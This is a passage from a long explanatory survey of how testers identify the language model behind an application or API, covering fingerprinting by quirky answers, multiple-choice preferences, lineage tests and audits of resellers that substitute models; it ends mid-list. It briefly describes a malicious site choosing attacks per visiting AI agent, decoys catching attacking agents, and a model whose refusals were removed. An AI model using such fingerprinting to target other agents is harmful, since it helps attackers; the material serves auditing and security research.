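The models were from 2024, and the researchers built the applications themselves. Two later studies rebuilt LLMmap to compare it with their own methods, and it did worse in both. Bhardwaj and Mishra measured 74.4 percent accuracy among 14 models, after training the network at low temperatures and testing it at high ones. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) measured 36.6 percent among 27 models, inside applications whose system prompts were often much longer. Their reference answers came from a single general-purpose prompt. When they used reference answers from many prompts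 and only 12 candidates, LLMmap reached 57.4 percent. These figures may understate LLMmap's accuracy, since researchers have little incentive to tune a rival's tool, but a tester clearly should not expect 95 percent on an unfamiliar application.

### One-word answers

LLMmap's questions are odd enough for an alert operator to notice. Another approach asks something very ordinary many times and counts the answers.

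Asking a model for a random number can help identify it because language models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six models for random numbers and found their choices strongly biased even at high temperatures. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked each model 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

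Bruckner's full set has ten such tasks, including naming a colour, naming a city and flipping a coin, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. That makes 40 sets of answers per model. He collected them from 165 models through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many providers. This took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44 in total.

To compare two models, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If one model gives answer *i* with probability *p*ᵢ and the other with probability *q*ᵢ, and *m*ᵢ is the average of the two, then

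JSD = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ)

The result is 0 bits when the distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no answer in common.

Suppose two models must choose between red, blue and green. The first gives these answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The average probabilities are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from these averages is about 0.345 bits for the first model and 0.320 bits for the second. The mean of these two values is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the models, about 0.33 bits. Bruckner calculates this divergence for each of the 40 sets and averages the results.

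The typical distance between two halves of one model's answers was 0.140, compared with 0.463 between different models. For the same model served by two hosting companies, it was typically 0.227, so the host has some influence, but usually much less than the model.

The distances also give some evidence of ancestry. Bruckner found each model's nearest neighbour among the rest and guessed that the two belonged to the same family. This was right 59.5 percent of the time, against 18.4 percent by chance. Reliability varied widely by family. Every model assigned to the GLM family, from the Chinese company Z.ai, belonged to it, while only half of those assigned to Qwen did. Heavy further training can erase the family resemblance, which limits its use in testing whether one model descends from another.

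Checking a claimed identity is easier than guessing an unknown one. The auditor collects answers from a trusted copy of the model and from the service under test, and accepts the claim if the distance between the two groups of answers is below a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more impostors but also rejects more honest services. The equal error rate, measured at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common, was 7.3 percent here. It was 10.6 percent with eight of the 40 sets, or about 120 one-word answers.

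An error rate of 7.3 percent is tolerable for checking whether a service runs one particular model, but poor for finding which of many models it runs. If a tester compared an unknown service with all 165 models at that threshold, about a dozen wrong ones would match.

The most striking match was between Palmyra X5, which the American company Writer markets as its own proprietary model, and the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. Their answers were 0.141 apart, almost exactly the typical distance between two halves of one model's answers. Bruckner calls the two indistinguishable by this test, but he presents the anomalies as statistical findings and does not allege fraud. The match applies to the service as OpenRouter delivered it in July 2026. It can't show whether Writer trained the model further, or on what terms it might have used Qwen.

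The method is better suited to an operator checking a rented model than to an outsider using the bookshop's chat box. Bruckner set the system prompt and temperature himself, which an outsider can't do. He also excluded models whose reasoning can't be switched off, including several leading ones, because a word chosen after hidden reasoning doesn't reflect the same raw preferences.

### Multiple-choice questions

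Yan and colleagues' method, CAPTA, also relies on models' arbitrary preferences, but it restricts the possible answers. It reverses the usual roles, because a website identifies the model behind a visiting agent by asking it questions disguised as the sort of check that keeps out bots. The bookshop could use CAPTA to identify the models behind its customers' shopping agents, and a malicious site could use it to choose an attack to suit each visitor.

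The phrasing of a question matters a great deal. Yan and colleagues offered four models the same six animals under two different questions, 20 times each. When the question asked for the most iconic symbol of Africa, all four chose the lion every time. When it simply asked for an African animal, they split:

| Model | Most frequent choice | Times out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Giraffe | 20 |
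| Claude Sonnet 5 | Elephant | 18 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Zebra | 17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Lion | 20 |

Changing the list of options can also help tell models apart. If every model picks the same option, removing it makes them give their second choices, which may differ. Yan and colleagues had a language model search for good lists this way, and the average accuracy of a single question rose from 47 to 67 percent.

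CAPTA then calculates which known model was most likely to produce the observed answers. Suppose an unknown model answers red, red, blue. The first of the two invented models would produce that sequence with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.108, and the second with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002. Three answers are therefore enough to make the first model 54 times as likely to be the source. CAPTA also adds one to the number of times each known model chose each option, so that a single unusual answer can't rule a model out.

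With ten questions, CAPTA identified 25 current models with an average accuracy of 99 percent. The hardest pair, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, took about twenty questions to separate reliably. This accuracy isn't directly comparable to Bruckner's 59.5 percent, because CAPTA has reference answers from the model to be identified, while Bruckner's family test withholds them and relies on related models.

Identifying the model was harder when it ran inside a real agent. Across four agent programs and seven models, accuracy was 94.1 percent with ten answers and 99.7 percent with 30. The lowest accuracy with ten answers was 67.1 percent, for Claude Sonnet 5 inside the agent program OpenClaw. OpenClaw adds a warning that outside content is untrustworthy, and Yan and colleagues suspect that this warning shifted the model's choices.

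### Questions that follow from the answers

A bookshop assistant may refuse to discuss African animals. AdaptPrint, Li and colleagues' method, deals with this by asking questions about the application's own subject. In their test, a filter for off-topic questions stopped 133 of LLMmap's 144 attempts and 3 of AdaptPrint's 54.

The earlier *Hide and Seek* (Iourovitski, Sharma and Talwar, 2024) also used a language model to write the questions, while a second model tried to identify which two of several anonymous models were related. The first model then revised its questions based on the result. The method identified the correct family 72 percent of the time.

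AdaptPrint goes further by using the target's own answer as material for the next comparison. Suppose the tester asks the bookshop's assistant how to choose between a hardback and an e-book for a long trip. AdaptPrint compares the assistant with each candidate model in three ways:

1. It puts the same question to the candidates and compares their answers with the assistant's.
2. It gives the candidates the beginning of the assistant's answer, has them continue it, and compares the results with what the assistant actually wrote. It does this from three different starting points and keeps the best two scores.
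3. It asks the assistant a follow-up question based on its answer, gives the candidates the same conversation, and compares the replies.

Each comparison combines how similar two texts are in meaning with the share of short word sequences they have in common. The candidate with the highest total is the predicted match.

The second and third steps are based on the idea that a hidden system prompt has less influence once the model's context contains a long stretch of the assistant's own text. Li and colleagues tested the underlying assumption on four small open-weight models, and each generally assigned the highest probability to text it had written itself.

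The next test covered 12 target models inside 18 applications, with 27 candidate models. With three opening questions, AdaptPrint ranked the right model first in 80.6 percent of cases and among the top five in 92.1 percent. With only one, it was right 56 to 66 percent of the time, depending on the question. It did badly on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, whose long answers shared a smaller proportion of their word sequences with anything else.

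Because the method adapts to each target, nobody can prepare the reference answers in advance. Every candidate model has to answer again for each target, although Li and colleagues put the cost at only about four cents per target. The method also assumes that the same model answers every question, which may not be true if the application uses a router.

### Reading ordinary output

All these methods require the tester to choose what the model reads. The tester can't always do this, for example when a model summarises documents inside a system and the tester sees only the summaries. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) calls identification "active" when the tester can submit queries and "passive" when the tester can only observe.

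Passive identification relies on writing style. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) compared how often models use particular words and grammatical constructions, and found that models from the same family tend to write alike. The patterns also changed with the type of text, so a profile built from news articles may not fit customer emails well.

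Bhardwaj and Mishra combined the two approaches. For the passive part, they trained a text classifier on 14 models' replies to 5,000 ordinary user requests. Given ten replies from an unfamiliar application, it named the right model 79.4 percent of the time, slightly better than their version of LLMmap. They then took a weighted average of the two sets of probabilities:

*P*(model) = α × *P*(model, from LLMmap) + (1 − α) × *P*(model, from ordinary output)

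The two methods combined reached 86.5 percent, which suggests they often fail on different cases. Adding the results of asking the model its name lowered the figure to 85.6 percent.

Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues had even less information. They wanted to identify the model driving an automated attack on a server, but could see only what the attacker did there. They built decoy services that required a visitor to state its model and write a short explanation before receiving fake credentials. They identified 15 models with about 90 percent accuracy from the stated names and the style of the explanations. When they told agents to give a false name, the writing still helped to identify the models.

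### When the right answer is not on the list

Most of the accuracy figures above come from closed-set tests, in which the right model is always one of the candidates. A closed-set classifier can only return names from its list. If the bookshop runs a model released last week, LLMmap's classifier will still return one of its 42 models, with no sign that the name is wrong.

Open-set identification allows for models that the classifier was not trained on. LLMmap's open-set version drops the final layer and keeps the list of 384 numbers as a signature. Pasquini and colleagues trained the network to give similar signatures to applications that run the same model and different signatures to those that don't. The tester compares an unknown application's signature with those in a database and picks the closest match. Anyone who can query a new model can add its signature without retraining the network.

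This flexibility lowers accuracy. The open-set version was right 91 percent of the time for models that the network had seen in training, but only 81.2 percent of the time when Pasquini and colleagues left a model out of training and just added its signature to the database. The lower figure is more realistic, because new models appear much faster than anyone retrains the tool.

If a model isn't in the database, the correct answer is "none of these". LLMmap detects such models with a separate classifier, which uses the pattern of distances to all the known signatures and was right about 82 percent of the time. AdaptPrint accepts its best candidate only if that candidate leads the runner-up by a clear margin. CAPTA rejects a match when the answers are too improbable for any known model. With 20 known models and 30 questions, it rejected 89.9 percent of unknown models and correctly identified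 94.7 percent of known ones. With only five known models, it rejected 97.9 percent of unknown ones. Unknown models are harder to detect when the database is larger because there are more known models they could resemble.

### From a name to "open" or "proprietary"

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change its answers, so none of these methods can detect whether the weights are public. The tester has to identify the model first and then look up how its developer released it.

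A model's exact name is enough to tell whether it is open-weight or proprietary, but its family or developer may not be. OpenAI sells proprietary models and has also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and Google makes both the proprietary Gemini and the open-weight Gemma. A model that is probably from Google could therefore be either kind, but one that is probably a Gemma model is probably open-weight, even if the tester never learns which Gemma model it is.

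Some identification mistakes don't affect whether a model is classed as open-weight or proprietary. LLMmap confuses Llama 3 70B with Smaug, for example, but both have public weights. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.5 to Llama 3 70B, 0.3 to Smaug and 0.2 to GPT-4o. Its best single guess has only a 50% chance of being right, but the probability that the model is open-weight is 0.8. This figure is reliable only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate and the right model is on its list.

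A result of "none of these" is very weak evidence of whether the model is open-weight or proprietary. The application may run a new proprietary model, an obscure open-weight one, or a derivative that has drifted too far from its base to be recognisable. A close match can also be ambiguous, because an application that answers just like Kimi K2.5 may be running Kimi K2.5 itself or a private derivative of it.

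## How can a tester tell that a model was fine-tuned from a public one?

Suppose the bookshop's supplier downloaded Llama 3.1, trained it on some old customer emails and called the result PaigeTurner. No database of known models includes PaigeTurner, so a tool such as LLMmap can at best return Llama's name. The tester therefore tries to find out whether the model descends from Llama 3.1 or from another public model that the supplier might have used.

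Buyers sometimes need to know this too. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives the example of a company that pays a vendor to fine-tune a particular base model, then wants to check that the vendor used that model and that later updates still descend from it.

The candidate base models are public, so the tester can study them before sending the bookshop a single question.

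### Counting matching words

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a derivative should continue many sentences in the same way as its parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built a statistical test on this idea:

1. The tester collects hundreds or thousands of unfinished sentences whose next word is hard to guess. "To be or not to" is useless, because nearly every model continues with "be". "Scholars carefully examined the fragile" is better, because many words would fit.
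2. The tester sends every sentence to the suspect model, to the candidate parent and to several control models, and records only the first token of each reply. The controls are models of a similar kind that are certainly not the suspect's ancestors.
3. For each comparison, the tester calculates the agreement μ, which is the number of sentences on which the two models gave the same token, divided by the number of sentences.
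4. The suspect counts as a derivative if it agrees with the candidate significantly more than with every control.

The controls are necessary because unrelated models often agree. Among 57 small pre-trained models, the average pair agreed on 33 percent of the sentences. Two sizes of GPT-2 agreed on 64 percent, although neither was derived from the other. A tester therefore can't conclude much from 62 percent agreement without knowing how often unrelated models agree.

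Say the tester sends 500 sentences. PaigeTurner agrees with Llama on 310 of them (62 percent) and with the closest control on 240 (48 percent). Nikolić and colleagues use a z-test, which treats these figures as two independent samples. The average rate is 0.55, so the standard error of the gap is

√(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.031

The gap of 0.14 is about 4.5 standard errors. If Llama and the control were equally close to PaigeTurner, chance would produce a gap this large in Llama's favour about four times in a million. The tester repeats the calculation for every control and applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for running several tests at once. With ten controls, the smallest probability must be below 0.005 and the largest below 0.05. PaigeTurner passes easily, since the gaps for the other nine controls are even larger.

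However, the samples aren't really independent, because both models continued the same 500 sentences, and some sentences are easier than others for either model to match. A paired test removes this shared difficulty by counting only the sentences on which exactly one of the two models matched PaigeTurner. If both matched on 200 sentences, for example, then Llama alone matched on 110 and the control alone on 40. If the two models were equally close to PaigeTurner, those 150 sentences should split roughly evenly, and the two counts would typically differ by about √150, or 12. They actually differ by 70, which is 5.7 times as much, so the simpler calculation understated the evidence in this example.

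Nikolić and colleagues tried their test on two collections of models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. One has 10 base models, each with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and 100 derivatives. The other has 57 smaller base models, 383 derivatives, and 148 models with no known relatives in the collection. Precision is the share of the test's positive results that were correct, and recall is the share of true derivatives it found.

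| Sentences | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 sentences, recall reached 89 percent for the larger models and 82 percent for the smaller ones. Choosing sentences on which the known models tend to disagree gave similar results with only 500.

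Here, precision fell as the number of sentences grew, even though more data normally makes a statistical test more accurate. With a large sample, the test can detect small similarities that are real but unrelated to descent, such as those between two models that learned from the same websites. The test shows that the suspect is unusually close to the candidate, and the tester infers descent from that.

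Badly chosen control models cause more errors. With only four controls picked at random, precision dropped to 55 percent for the larger models and below 10 percent for the more varied smaller ones. If the suspect model writes code and none of the controls do, any coding model will look like its parent.

Precision was close to 100 percent when the test checked one named parent instead of searching through all the candidates. But Nikolić and colleagues chose the false parents for that experiment at random. A real tester's wrong guess would probably be a model similar to the true parent, which is harder to rule out.

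### Stemma and shared mistakes

Stemma, the method described in *STEMMA*, treats shared mistakes as evidence that two models are related. A teacher who suspects two pupils of copying likewise looks at the questions they both got wrong, since pupils can easily reach the right answer separately.

Like CAPTA, it asks multiple-choice questions, which reduce anything a model might write to one of four decisions. The questions come from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions on many subjects. From 3,000 of them, Stemma selects 40 for each candidate base model according to three criteria:

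- **Stability:** The model must choose the same answer in more than half of the trials when the options change places. This removes questions on which it is really choosing the letter B.
- **Robustness:** The model should give its chosen answer a much higher probability than the runner-up, so that a little fine-tuning is unlikely to change the choice.
- **Specificity:** The chosen answer must be wrong, and an unrelated model must choose it less than half the time.

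The tester then asks the suspect each of the 40 questions four times, with the options in a different order each time. The score is the share of these 160 trials in which the suspect gives the same wrong answer as the base model. An unreadable reply counts as a mismatch.

In one example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B made the same choice as the original on 32 of 40 random questions, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so on 21. On the 40 selected questions, the instruction-tuned version matched the original 39 times and Qwen3-1.7B matched it 10 times, as often as blind guessing would.

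Stemma's developers tested it on 56 public models in seven groups, three of them from Qwen. Each group contained a pre-trained model, its instruction-tuned version and six other variants. Comparing each of the 14 pre-trained and instruction-tuned models with every other model gave 770 pairs, of which 98 were related and 672 were not.

Stemma's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.967. This is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With a threshold that let through at most 1 percent of the unrelated pairs, Stemma detected 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8 percent) and raised at most six false alarms.

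The developers chose that threshold using the same 770 pairs. A tester has to choose one beforehand and may do somewhat worse. As with Bruckner's one-word answers, false matches also become more likely as the tester tries more candidates.

In a separate experiment, the developers changed the application layer but not the weights. They ran the seven instruction-tuned models under 11 alternative settings each, including system prompts, retrieved documents, instructions to reason step by step, and a role-play as Stephen Hawking. Together with the 14 original models, this made 91 instances and 1,260 pairs. The AUC was 0.995, and the detection rate was 93.5 percent at a 1 percent false positive rate. This is encouraging for testing real applications, but none of the 77 altered instances was an outside company's fine-tuned model behind a system prompt, which is what the bookshop would be running.

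The bookshop's assistant may also decline to answer 160 exam questions. Each refusal would lower the score, so a low score from a narrow application is poor evidence that the model is unrelated.

### Other signals

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMPrint, a method that uses the base model's weights to construct prompts that make the model only slightly more likely to say one word than another, such as "cat" rather than "dog". A model derived from that base usually favours the same word, while an unrelated model could easily favour the other. The tester sends the suspect model 300 such prompts, 100 times each, to see which word comes up more often for each prompt. Constructing the prompts for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 60 hours on one graphics processor, and checking a suspect took 28 minutes. The application's operator would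 probably notice the 30,000 requests.

ZeroPrint measures how a model's answers change when the question changes slightly. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced three words in a request with similar words and recorded how the meaning of the answer shifted. They argue mathematically that this shift carries more information about the weights than the answer itself. They tested ZeroPrint on 149 model instances from LeaFBench, a benchmark from *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). It needed only 200 requests per model, but its AUC was 0.720 and it found just 36.6 percent of related pairs at a 1 percent false positive rate.

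Stemma's developers also ran these methods on their own 770 pairs. They first used each model's usual input format, which is plain text for pre-trained models and a template that marks the text as a user's message for chat models. They then repeated the comparison with plain text for every model. The table gives the AUC.

| Method | Usual format for each model | Plain text for all |
|---|---|---|
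| Next-token agreement | 0.556 | 0.988 |
| LLMmap | 0.665 | 0.652 |
| LLMPrint, reduced version | 0.516 | 0.625 |
| ZeroPrint | 0.617 | 0.807 |
| Stemma | 0.967 | 0.965 |

Next-token agreement went from almost useless to the best of the five. This is probably because a chat model replies to an unfinished sentence in a user's message, perhaps by asking what the user meant, instead of continuing it. The first word of that reply reveals very little about the model's parent. An outside tester can't avoid this, because the bookshop's software puts every question into the template. The tester can also put the candidate's questions into a template, but this helped only partly, giving an AUC of 0.722 with instruction-tuned models as the candidates.

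The LLMPrint figures are less informative because the developers used a third of the prompts and a fifth of the optimisation steps, as the full method would have taken too long. Hu and colleagues measured AUCs between 0.94 and 0.99 in their own experiments.

A newer method, described by Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, works with ordinary long answers. The tester lets the suspect model answer questions freely, then calculates the probability that the candidate base model and several unrelated reference models each assign to every token of those answers. A small neural network compares the patterns. If PaigeTurner descends from Llama, its answers should follow Llama's probabilities more closely than those of the reference models.

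This method, TOPF, works well with random sampling because differently worded answers can have similar probability patterns. It also works on reasoning models, whose long outputs vary widely. Across six base models, its AUC ranged from 0.82 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.00 for Qwen2.5 7B. At a 3 percent false positive rate, it detected 54 percent of the Llama derivatives and all of the Qwen ones. A tester who gets a negative result should therefore check how well the method works for the suspected base model.

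### How the type of modification affects detection

Stemma's overall figures mix several kinds of modification. Hu and colleagues report fine-tuning and quantisation separately. Quantisation means storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. These are LLMPrint's detection rates when it could see only the suspect's text, with the number of derivatives tested in brackets:

| Base model | Further training | Quantisation |
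|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.4% (90) | 83.3% (24) |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 89.3% (103) | 98.4% (64) |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.8% (48) | 81.2% (69) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 96.1% (102) | 88.9% (63) |
| SmolLM2 135M | 86.7% (120) | 90.0% (10) |

False positives never exceeded 1.5 percent. For three of the five base models, LLMPrint missed quantised models more often than fine-tuned ones, even though quantisation involves no new training. Some groups are small, so a single miss among the 24 quantised Llama models lowers the detection rate by four percentage points.

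**Light and heavy training.** LLMPrint identified most of the further-trained models in the table, which were popular downloads. The ones it missed had often lost general ability. The missed Mistral derivatives scored an average of 22 points below Mistral, counting only the test, out of three standard ones, on which each had dropped most. Hu and colleagues conclude that these models had changed too much from their base to be recognised. This explanation is less convincing for the missed derivatives of the other four base models, where the average drop was 6 to 9 points.

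Heavy training can hide a model's origin even from a tester who has the weights. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B with the original. Two older measures of weight similarity fell clearly for some versions, but the score from the paper's own method stayed close to its maximum. *AWM*, which presents another weight-based method, lists extensive continued pretraining and reinforcement learning among the steps that make a model's origin hard to identify. Composer 2 went through both, so a test of its answers might well have missed the Kimi base that its identifier revealed.

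**Merging.** Developers can combine the weights of several models, for example by averaging them, so a merged model can have more than one parent. LLMPrint detected 64 of 70 merged models that contained Llama 3 8B. Detection can fail when the parent's share is small. *SELF* (2025), which compares weights directly, identified 97.9 percent of related pairs at a 1 percent false positive rate on 65 models from LeaFBench. But it and the other methods in the comparison all failed on dot-v2.7, which contains only a very small proportion of TinyLlama.

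In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). The student may then sound like the teacher without containing any of the teacher's weights. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by training a Llama model on answers from its own R1, so the weights descend from Llama but much of the behaviour comes from R1. Stemma's benchmark counts such a model as a relative of its base model, not of its teacher.

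A tester can't fully separate these two kinds of resemblance from text alone, but can by comparing weights. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, remove the structure that training produces in all models of a given design, then compare what remains. On small networks and GPT-2 models, their score perfectly separated descendants that were fine-tuned, quantised or pruned (had weights that contribute little deleted) from models that were independent or merely distilled. It also correctly classified ten public Llama 2 models, three related and seven not. If the bookshop will share the weight file, the tester should compare weights before trying exam questions.

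### What a match leaves unknown

Even if every test links PaigeTurner to Llama 3.1, the tester still doesn't know how it descends from Llama. The agreement between two models is the same in both directions, so the tests can't distinguish a parent from a child, or either from a sibling. The supplier may have started from somebody else's fine-tuned Llama and inherited that person's mistakes and licence terms. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* tries to recover whole family trees. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model gives to its training examples, and later descendants should inherit part of that increase. Measuring it requires the training examples, which an outsider rarely has.

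A tester also can't tell from a match what the supplier's training data contained. Even if PaigeTurner was trained on customer emails with the addresses still in them, its match with Llama would look the same.

The score also doesn't measure the amount of training. Nikolić and colleagues note that agreement depends on both how intensively a developer fine-tuned the model and how far the new task is from the old one. An agreement of 62 percent could result from brief training on something unusual or from long training on text much like Llama's original training data.

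For a security tester, the most important unknown is whether the model's safety training survived. Stemma's benchmark includes an "abliterated" version of Qwen3-1.7B, meaning its uploader removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Stemma correctly identifies it as a relative of Qwen3. PaigeTurner may never have had safety training. Meta published Llama 3.1 both as a plain pre-trained model and as an instruction-tuned one with safety training, and Stemma treats the two as one family. The tester has to send PaigeTurner requests to find out which ones it refuses.

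## When does identification from behaviour fail?

PaigeTurner's match with Llama 3.1 could also be wrong. PaigeTurner's real parent model may be missing from the tester's list, the bookshop's system prompt may have changed the answers, or a reseller may be sending some of the questions to a different model. Researchers have proposed remedies for each problem and measured how well most of the remedies work.

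### Unknown models and models that copy each other

As with LLMmap, a tester needs a separate detector to recognise when a model isn't in the database. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), a study of the models behind coding agents, trained such a detector on one set of unknown models and tested it on another, since it would probably do better on models it had already seen.

Every such detector has a threshold, and moving it trades one kind of error for another. Li and colleagues tested AdaptPrint with the right model among the candidates and again with that model removed. Requiring a bigger lead over the runner-up made AdaptPrint reject more of the models missing from the candidates, but also more correct answers. CAPTA rejects about 90 percent of unknown models, at a threshold Yan and colleagues set to reject about 5 percent of known ones.

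Other methods do much worse. *FLIPS* (2026) is designed to recognise particular deployments, so the same model with different settings counts as a different target. It flagged 41.1 percent of the deployments it had never seen, but only 22.9 percent of its flags were correct, compared with about 10 percent for random flagging. *DistDNA* (2026) reports better results from a detector that also measures how much a model's answers vary and whether different questions point to the same candidate. It correctly named and accepted more than twice as many known models as LLMmap's own detector.

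Models are harder to identify from behaviour when they have learned from each other's answers. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) warns that most leading models may already be distilled from one another, so some resemblance between any two is to be expected. To find which model a student model learned from, the paper's method uses the student's original base model as a reference. If PaigeTurner shares a habit with Qwen that its base model, Llama 3.1, lacks, the habit probably came from later training. The experiments covered only students with a single teacher and a known base model, and an outside tester can seldom be sure of either.

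### The application layer changes the answers

Model Equality Testing (MET), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, compares a service's answers with those of a trusted copy, character by character. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test, RUT, that takes one answer per question from the service and many from a local copy. It ranks the service's answer among the local ones by how predictable its words are. If the service runs the same model as the local copy, the ranks should spread evenly between lowest and highest. RUT works with ordinary questions that a provider can't easily recognise as a test, but it needs a local copy, so it suits only open-weight models.

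Both tests depend on the exact words, which a system prompt can change. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, measured the effect by adding three different system prompts to five small open-weight models and leaving the weights alone. Every alarm was therefore false:

| System prompt added | MET | RUT | LLMmap, adapted | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
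| One generic sentence | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Customer-service instructions, about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All three | 67% | 53% | 20% | 7% |

An auditor using MET would have accused an honest provider in three cases out of five because of a single space.

AgentProv, the method in the last column, compares models by the tools they choose rather than by their wording. It gives the model a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that would do the job equally well. A given model picks each tool at a stable rate. Suppose the trusted copy picks three calendar tools 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time, and the service picks them 30, 60 and 10 percent of the time. The squared differences sum to 0.4² + 0.4² + 0² = 0.32. For two samples of 50 choices from the same model, the sum would average only about 0.02.

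AgentProv adds up these differences over 20 tasks, with 50 choices for each. It then pools the choices from both sources, splits them at random 1,000 times, and rejects the service if the real difference is larger than 95 percent of those from the random splits. The test took 1,000 requests and cost less than a dollar per service. It told the two models apart in all 630 pairs among 36 open-weight models and never rejected a model compared with itself.

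The 7 percent figure comes from one false alarm in 15 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 30 percent. That alarm came from a Gemma model that changed the format of its tool calls when it received the longest prompt. The auditor must also be able to give tools to the model, which the operator of the bookshop's assistant can do but its customers can't.

Hidden prompts are common. Wang and colleagues compared token counts for 75 services on OpenRouter and found that 44 percent deviated from the model's official template. When they tested nine services against local copies, AgentProv accepted seven, RUT two and MET one. Nobody outside those companies knows what the nine services ran, so we can't tell which test was right, but the disagreement casts some doubt on an earlier audit in which MET flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama services.

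Tool choices can also reflect a model's teacher. The models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers made similar choices regardless of their base. Three Hermes models share a training recipe but have different bases, and each made choices more like its own base's than like those of the other two. A close match in tool choices could therefore come from a shared base or a shared teacher.

### The supplier serves another model

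Sometimes the answers look wrong because the supplier has swapped the model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) is an audit of "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries the developers don't serve, and don't document where the requests go. Zhang and colleagues checked published research code from 92 projects at two conferences that called a language model through an API, and found that 21 used at least one shadow API. Searching for the same API addresses elsewhere led them to 17 services and 187 papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

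The audit then tested eight models at each of three resellers, for a total of 24 endpoints (addresses that accept requests for one model). LLMmap, extended to newer models, named the right model at all eight official endpoints, but 11 of the 24 reseller endpoints (45.83 percent) failed identification. Another three were identified correctly, but their answers were unusually far from the official model's.

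The 11 failures are quite varied:

| Model sold | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, open-weight | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B, open-weight | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash | A larger or newer model from the same developer | 4 |
| DeepSeek models | Another DeepSeek model, older or without reasoning | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | 1 |

Only the first three endpoints would change a tester's conclusion about whether the model is open-weight or proprietary. The four in the third row are odd, because a reseller who wants to save money has little reason to serve GPT-5 to a customer who paid for GPT-5 mini. LLMmap may have misidentified some of them.

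It is unclear how many mistakes to expect from LLMmap. Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints, three honest and three that substituted another model. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones in 3 percent of checks and missed 5 percent of the substitutions. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average. But when the developers of a rival test, described below, checked 16 models against themselves, LLMmap raised five false alarms, which would mean seven or eight for 24 honest endpoints.

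It is unclear which model two services were selling as GPT-5. LLMmap found their answers closest to those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model from China, but the match was weak. The distances were 20.9 and 23.5, whereas the official GPT-5 was 13.1 from its own reference. The two endpoints also scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a competition mathematics exam, where a model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done far worse. The services may have sent hard questions to GPT-5 and easier ones elsewhere, or used a model that wasn't in LLMmap's database. Zhang and colleagues write that a match "supports but does not prove backend identity" and doesn't establish the operator's intent.

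A test can also identify a model by name but miss a large change in its performance. LLMmap recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions dropped from 83.8 percent at Google to about 37 percent at the resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off.

### Testing what a model half knows

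*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checks a supplier's claim with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. Asking when the *Titanic* sank can't separate models, because they all answer 1912. If the question is too obscure, such as how many steps lead up a village church tower, a model may give a different number each time. Questions between these extremes, such as the page count of a half-forgotten novel's first edition, are more useful. A model may give the same wrong answer every time, such as 312, and this helps identify it because other models seldom make the same mistake.

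The test has three stages:

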